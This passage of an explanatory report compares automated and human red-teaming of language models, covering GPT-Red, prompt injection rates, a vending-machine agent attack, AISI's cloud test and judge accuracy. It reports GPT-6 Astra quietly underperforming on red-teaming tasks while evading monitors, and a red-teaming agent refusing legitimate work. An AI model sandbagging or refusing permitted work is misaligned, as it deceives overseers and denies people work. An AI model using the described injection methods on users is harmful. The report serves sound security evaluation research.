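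### What GPT-Red can change and what it can see

OpenAI limits GPT-Red to one tool response or a few ordinary files, and limits how often it can query the defender. Some tasks also restrict the length or format of an attack. When the goal is to obtain forbidden content through conversation, OpenAI rejects attacks that no plausible user would write. It also rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the model to translate it.

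GPT-Red's access to the defender is less realistic. *GPT-Red* reports that the attacker sometimes gets the defender's full record after a trial, often with the probability the defender assigned to each token. The thief who emails a company's office assistant would see only a reply, or nothing. If the assistant were sold to the public, the thief could buy a subscription, practice attacks on it and watch its visible actions, but wouldn't see the model's raw reasoning or know how the company had set up its own copy.

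Full access is therefore realistic for an insider or someone attacking a model with downloadable weights. It is also useful in training, where the aim is to find weaknesses quickly, but it would exaggerate the threat from an ordinary outsider. An evaluator could run the attacker once with the full record and once with only what an outsider would see, then report both success rates.

OpenAI's test on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office was closer to a real attack. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. But a real attacker would have had to build the simulation, and the test covered only one target.

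### Comparing GPT-Red with people

OpenAI reported in its announcement of *GPT-Red* that the system succeeded on 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios and the human results come from a competition in late 2025, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

The 13% is probably an average over individual attacks, which would mix beginners' efforts with experts'. It can't be the share of scenarios that people broke. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for every model, people found at least one working attack on 35% or more of the scenarios.

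The conditions may also have favoured GPT-Red. Most human attacks had to leave no trace in the assistant's final reply. If OpenAI's copy of the competition dropped that rule, GPT-Red had an easier task. GPT-5.1 was added to the competition late, so people had less time to learn its weaknesses.

GPT-Red probably has a large advantage over people at refining an attack once someone has chosen the scenario and the goal. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) quotes Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, calling it "extremely persistent" in working on an attack it has discovered. But OpenAI cautions that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

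OpenAI then used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to test it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the chat. Because GPT-5.6 was trained against GPT-Red, this is weak evidence of how well it would resist other attackers. It did worse on attacks hidden in documents and tool responses. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of these attacks in sets that OpenAI had kept out of training, some of them chosen for their strength.

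GPT-5.6 also resisted all the saved human attacks from the competition, but people had written those for older models. *The Attacker Moves Second* shows that replaying old attacks can mislead. Several defences let through only 1% or 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but over 95% once the attacker adapted to the defences.

### 674 attacks in three hours

Software can also set up the tests. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent from their company, Dreadnode, that takes a goal in plain language, chooses the attack methods, runs them, scores the results and writes a report. In a test they published in May 2026, the agent was given 68 goals for attacking Meta's Llama Scout. It ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code.

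The headline success rate of 85% is too high because it counts all 573 "findings" as successes, though only 401 attacks fully succeeded and 20 partly succeeded. The other 152 must be refusals, and the rate is 62% when they aren't counted as successes. The same model also served as both attacker and judge.

Llama Scout was a weak target. It dates from April 2025, and even attacks with no added disguise succeeded 80% of the time. The same prompts can give very different results on another model. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that 1,849 prompts produced violations 44% of the time on the leading open-weight model and under 1% of the time on the two best closed models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four leading models and found that the cost to an attacker of reliably breaking them varied more than a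 hundredfold.

Attacks on weak targets also tend not to work on strong ones. In the human competition, none of the successful attacks on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. Attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Hundreds of successes against Llama Scout therefore show how fast the agent works, but are weak evidence that it can imitate someone attacking a well-protected product. A criminal who wanted to use Llama Scout could also download it and train away the refusals instead of trying to get around them with prompts.

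The claim that the agent cuts weeks of work to hours is based on the company's experience, since Dheekonda and colleagues didn't compare the agent with expert operators. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) reports that a full assessment takes days, and that the agent sometimes refuses legitimate work because its underlying model classifies the request as harmful. Still, a small team could use such a tool to repeat routine checks on every new version of a product.

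### A five-step flaw for under £150

AISI tried automated attacks on a more realistic target, its own cloud computing platform. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a separate copy of the platform that had the same defences as the original but no real data. The simulated attacker began with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

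One frontier model used less than £150 in tokens to find a five-step route by which an ordinary user could have reached other users' work without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. All the models in the exercise together used less than £1,000 in tokens.

Staff time cost more than that. Two weeks' pay for one person on AISI's lowest salary is about £2,500, and engineering, security and cyber teams all took part. Having a model read the source code was the easiest method to start, but it took the most human time. It produced the most "high" and "critical" warnings, but many were less serious than the model had rated them or impossible to exploit, and only experienced engineers could tell which.

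AISI got more conclusive results by running the model as an agent on the live copy, or by having a security researcher direct it. Both approaches found the isolation fault behind the five-step route. Attacking the copy also tested AISI's monitoring. A basic commercial alert system raised no alarm, but a more advanced one detected some of the more aggressive behaviour. For an organisation that already has a separate copy of its system, attacking that copy may be the cheapest way to test with the clutter and defences that simulated networks often lack.

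### How wording changes the results

Even a fully automated attacker needs instructions, and a person usually writes them. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions varied in 13 ways and ranged in length from a single sentence to more than 500 words.

The researchers then tested the effect of wording. They took five real sets of instructions from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and AISI, and had a model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same attacking model produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

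| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Specificity | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The most specific instructions to the attacker succeeded most often for psychological harm, while the broadest succeeded most often for physical harm and harm to people's autonomy. A broad instruction lets the attacker choose whatever the model is least protected against, so a higher success rate doesn't make an instruction better. A team worried about one particular poison would do better to name it, even if the success rate is lower.

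The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker because it comes from comparing the five original documents, some with them and some without, which also differed in other ways. The researchers didn't control length separately either.

Feffer and colleagues estimate that, across their five targets, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). Oathout and colleagues found a much larger gap, between 44% and under 1%. The factors in Feffer and colleagues' statistical model together explained only about 10% of the variation in results.

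Rewriting instructions is still worth trying because it costs almost nothing, while a stronger attacker or more computing power can be expensive. The wording also limits what a test can find. If the instructions name only psychological harm, a low success rate is not evidence about weapons. Feffer and colleagues therefore want testers to publish their instructions, or at least describe them if the full text would be dangerous. A small team could write broad, intermediate and specific versions and divide its attacks among them.

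### How automated attackers go wrong

An attacker that earns rewards only for success tends to repeat whatever worked. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a trade-off between success and variety in earlier systems. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks when trained against a single defender. Training against several defenders with different weaknesses helped. A team that can't train its own attacker can at least count how many different methods succeeded, since 500 successes with one method may need only one fix.

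The attacker can also learn to fool the judge instead of the target. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four AI judges with human labels on 6,642 responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, and found the four little better than chance. They would have looked better if the sample had included plain refusals, but the flagged responses determine a reported success rate. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest after correction.

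This correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful, so a reported 60% with a precision of 40% becomes 24%. Unlike the formula for α, it leaves out successes that the judge missed. Adding more judges may not help, because the study found cases in which nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict. The choice of judge can also change which model looks weaker. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded more often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than on Claude Haiku according to one judge (40% against 24%), and less often according to another (36% against 64%).

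Automated attackers also find attacks that no person would use. Some exploit an ambiguity in the test's rules, so that the judge marks a harmless answer as a failure. Others need thousands of queries or information that only the developer has. Evaluators should exclude both kinds, but strange wording alone isn't a good reason to reject an attack, because criminals can also use AI to write attacks. Evaluators should instead consider whether the attacker in the threat model could find and deliver it.

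The attacking model may also hold back. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A low success rate could therefore mean that the target is strong or that the attacker held back. A cheap check is to include a target with a known weakness. If the attacker fails there too, its failures against other targets are weak evidence that those targets are secure.

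### What people still find

The best evidence that people outperform automated red-teaming comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while people succeeded every time. But the human result combined the efforts of more than 500 competition participants, and the study appeared in October 2025, before GPT-Red.

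More recent results favour software. GPT-Red outperformed people by a wide margin, even if the true gap is smaller than 84% to 13%, and AISI's engineers had not found the flaw in their own platform. AISI also reports that an automated method broke a defence against which human red-teamers had only one full success in over 3,700 hours. But AISI's researchers invented that method, so it is also an example of people finding a new kind of attack.

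GPT-Red's main claim to originality is uncertain. OpenAI says GPT-Red discovered a new type of attack that imitates the target's own reasoning, but people in the 2025 competition were already using that approach. It had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. OpenAI may have found it independently, but the example doesn't show software finding an attack that people had missed.

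People can also notice problems that nobody told them to look for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes testers who found that GPT-4o's speech feature sometimes imitated the user's voice by accident. An automated attacker whose judge scored only forbidden requests would have received no reward for finding this.

None of these comparisons gave skilled people and a current automated attacker the same access and time. The evidence suggests software is now better than people at finding a working attack once someone has specified the target and goal. There is much less evidence about which is better at inventing new kinds of attack, so a team that stopped using people to save money would be taking a risk.

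### Dividing the work

People should choose the threats, decide what the attacker may see and change, and write the instructions. Software can then produce variations, refine them against the target and rerun them all on each new version. A specially trained attacker isn't essential. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 roughly matched people with a single attack and did much better when it could query the target first.

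People also need to check the judge. Reading 100 flagged responses and 100 unflagged ones takes ten hours at three minutes each. If 60 of the flagged responses are real successes, the judge's precision is about 60%, give or take ten percentage points. If none of the 100 unflagged responses is a success, up to about 3% of all unflagged responses could still be successes, which would be 300 out of 10,000. For the most serious harms, it makes sense to read more unflagged responses.

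The remaining human time is probably best spent exploring without a fixed list of goals. One participant in the 2025 competition wrote a template that, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. When a tester finds something like that, the team can use the software to adapt it and try it on other scenarios and models.
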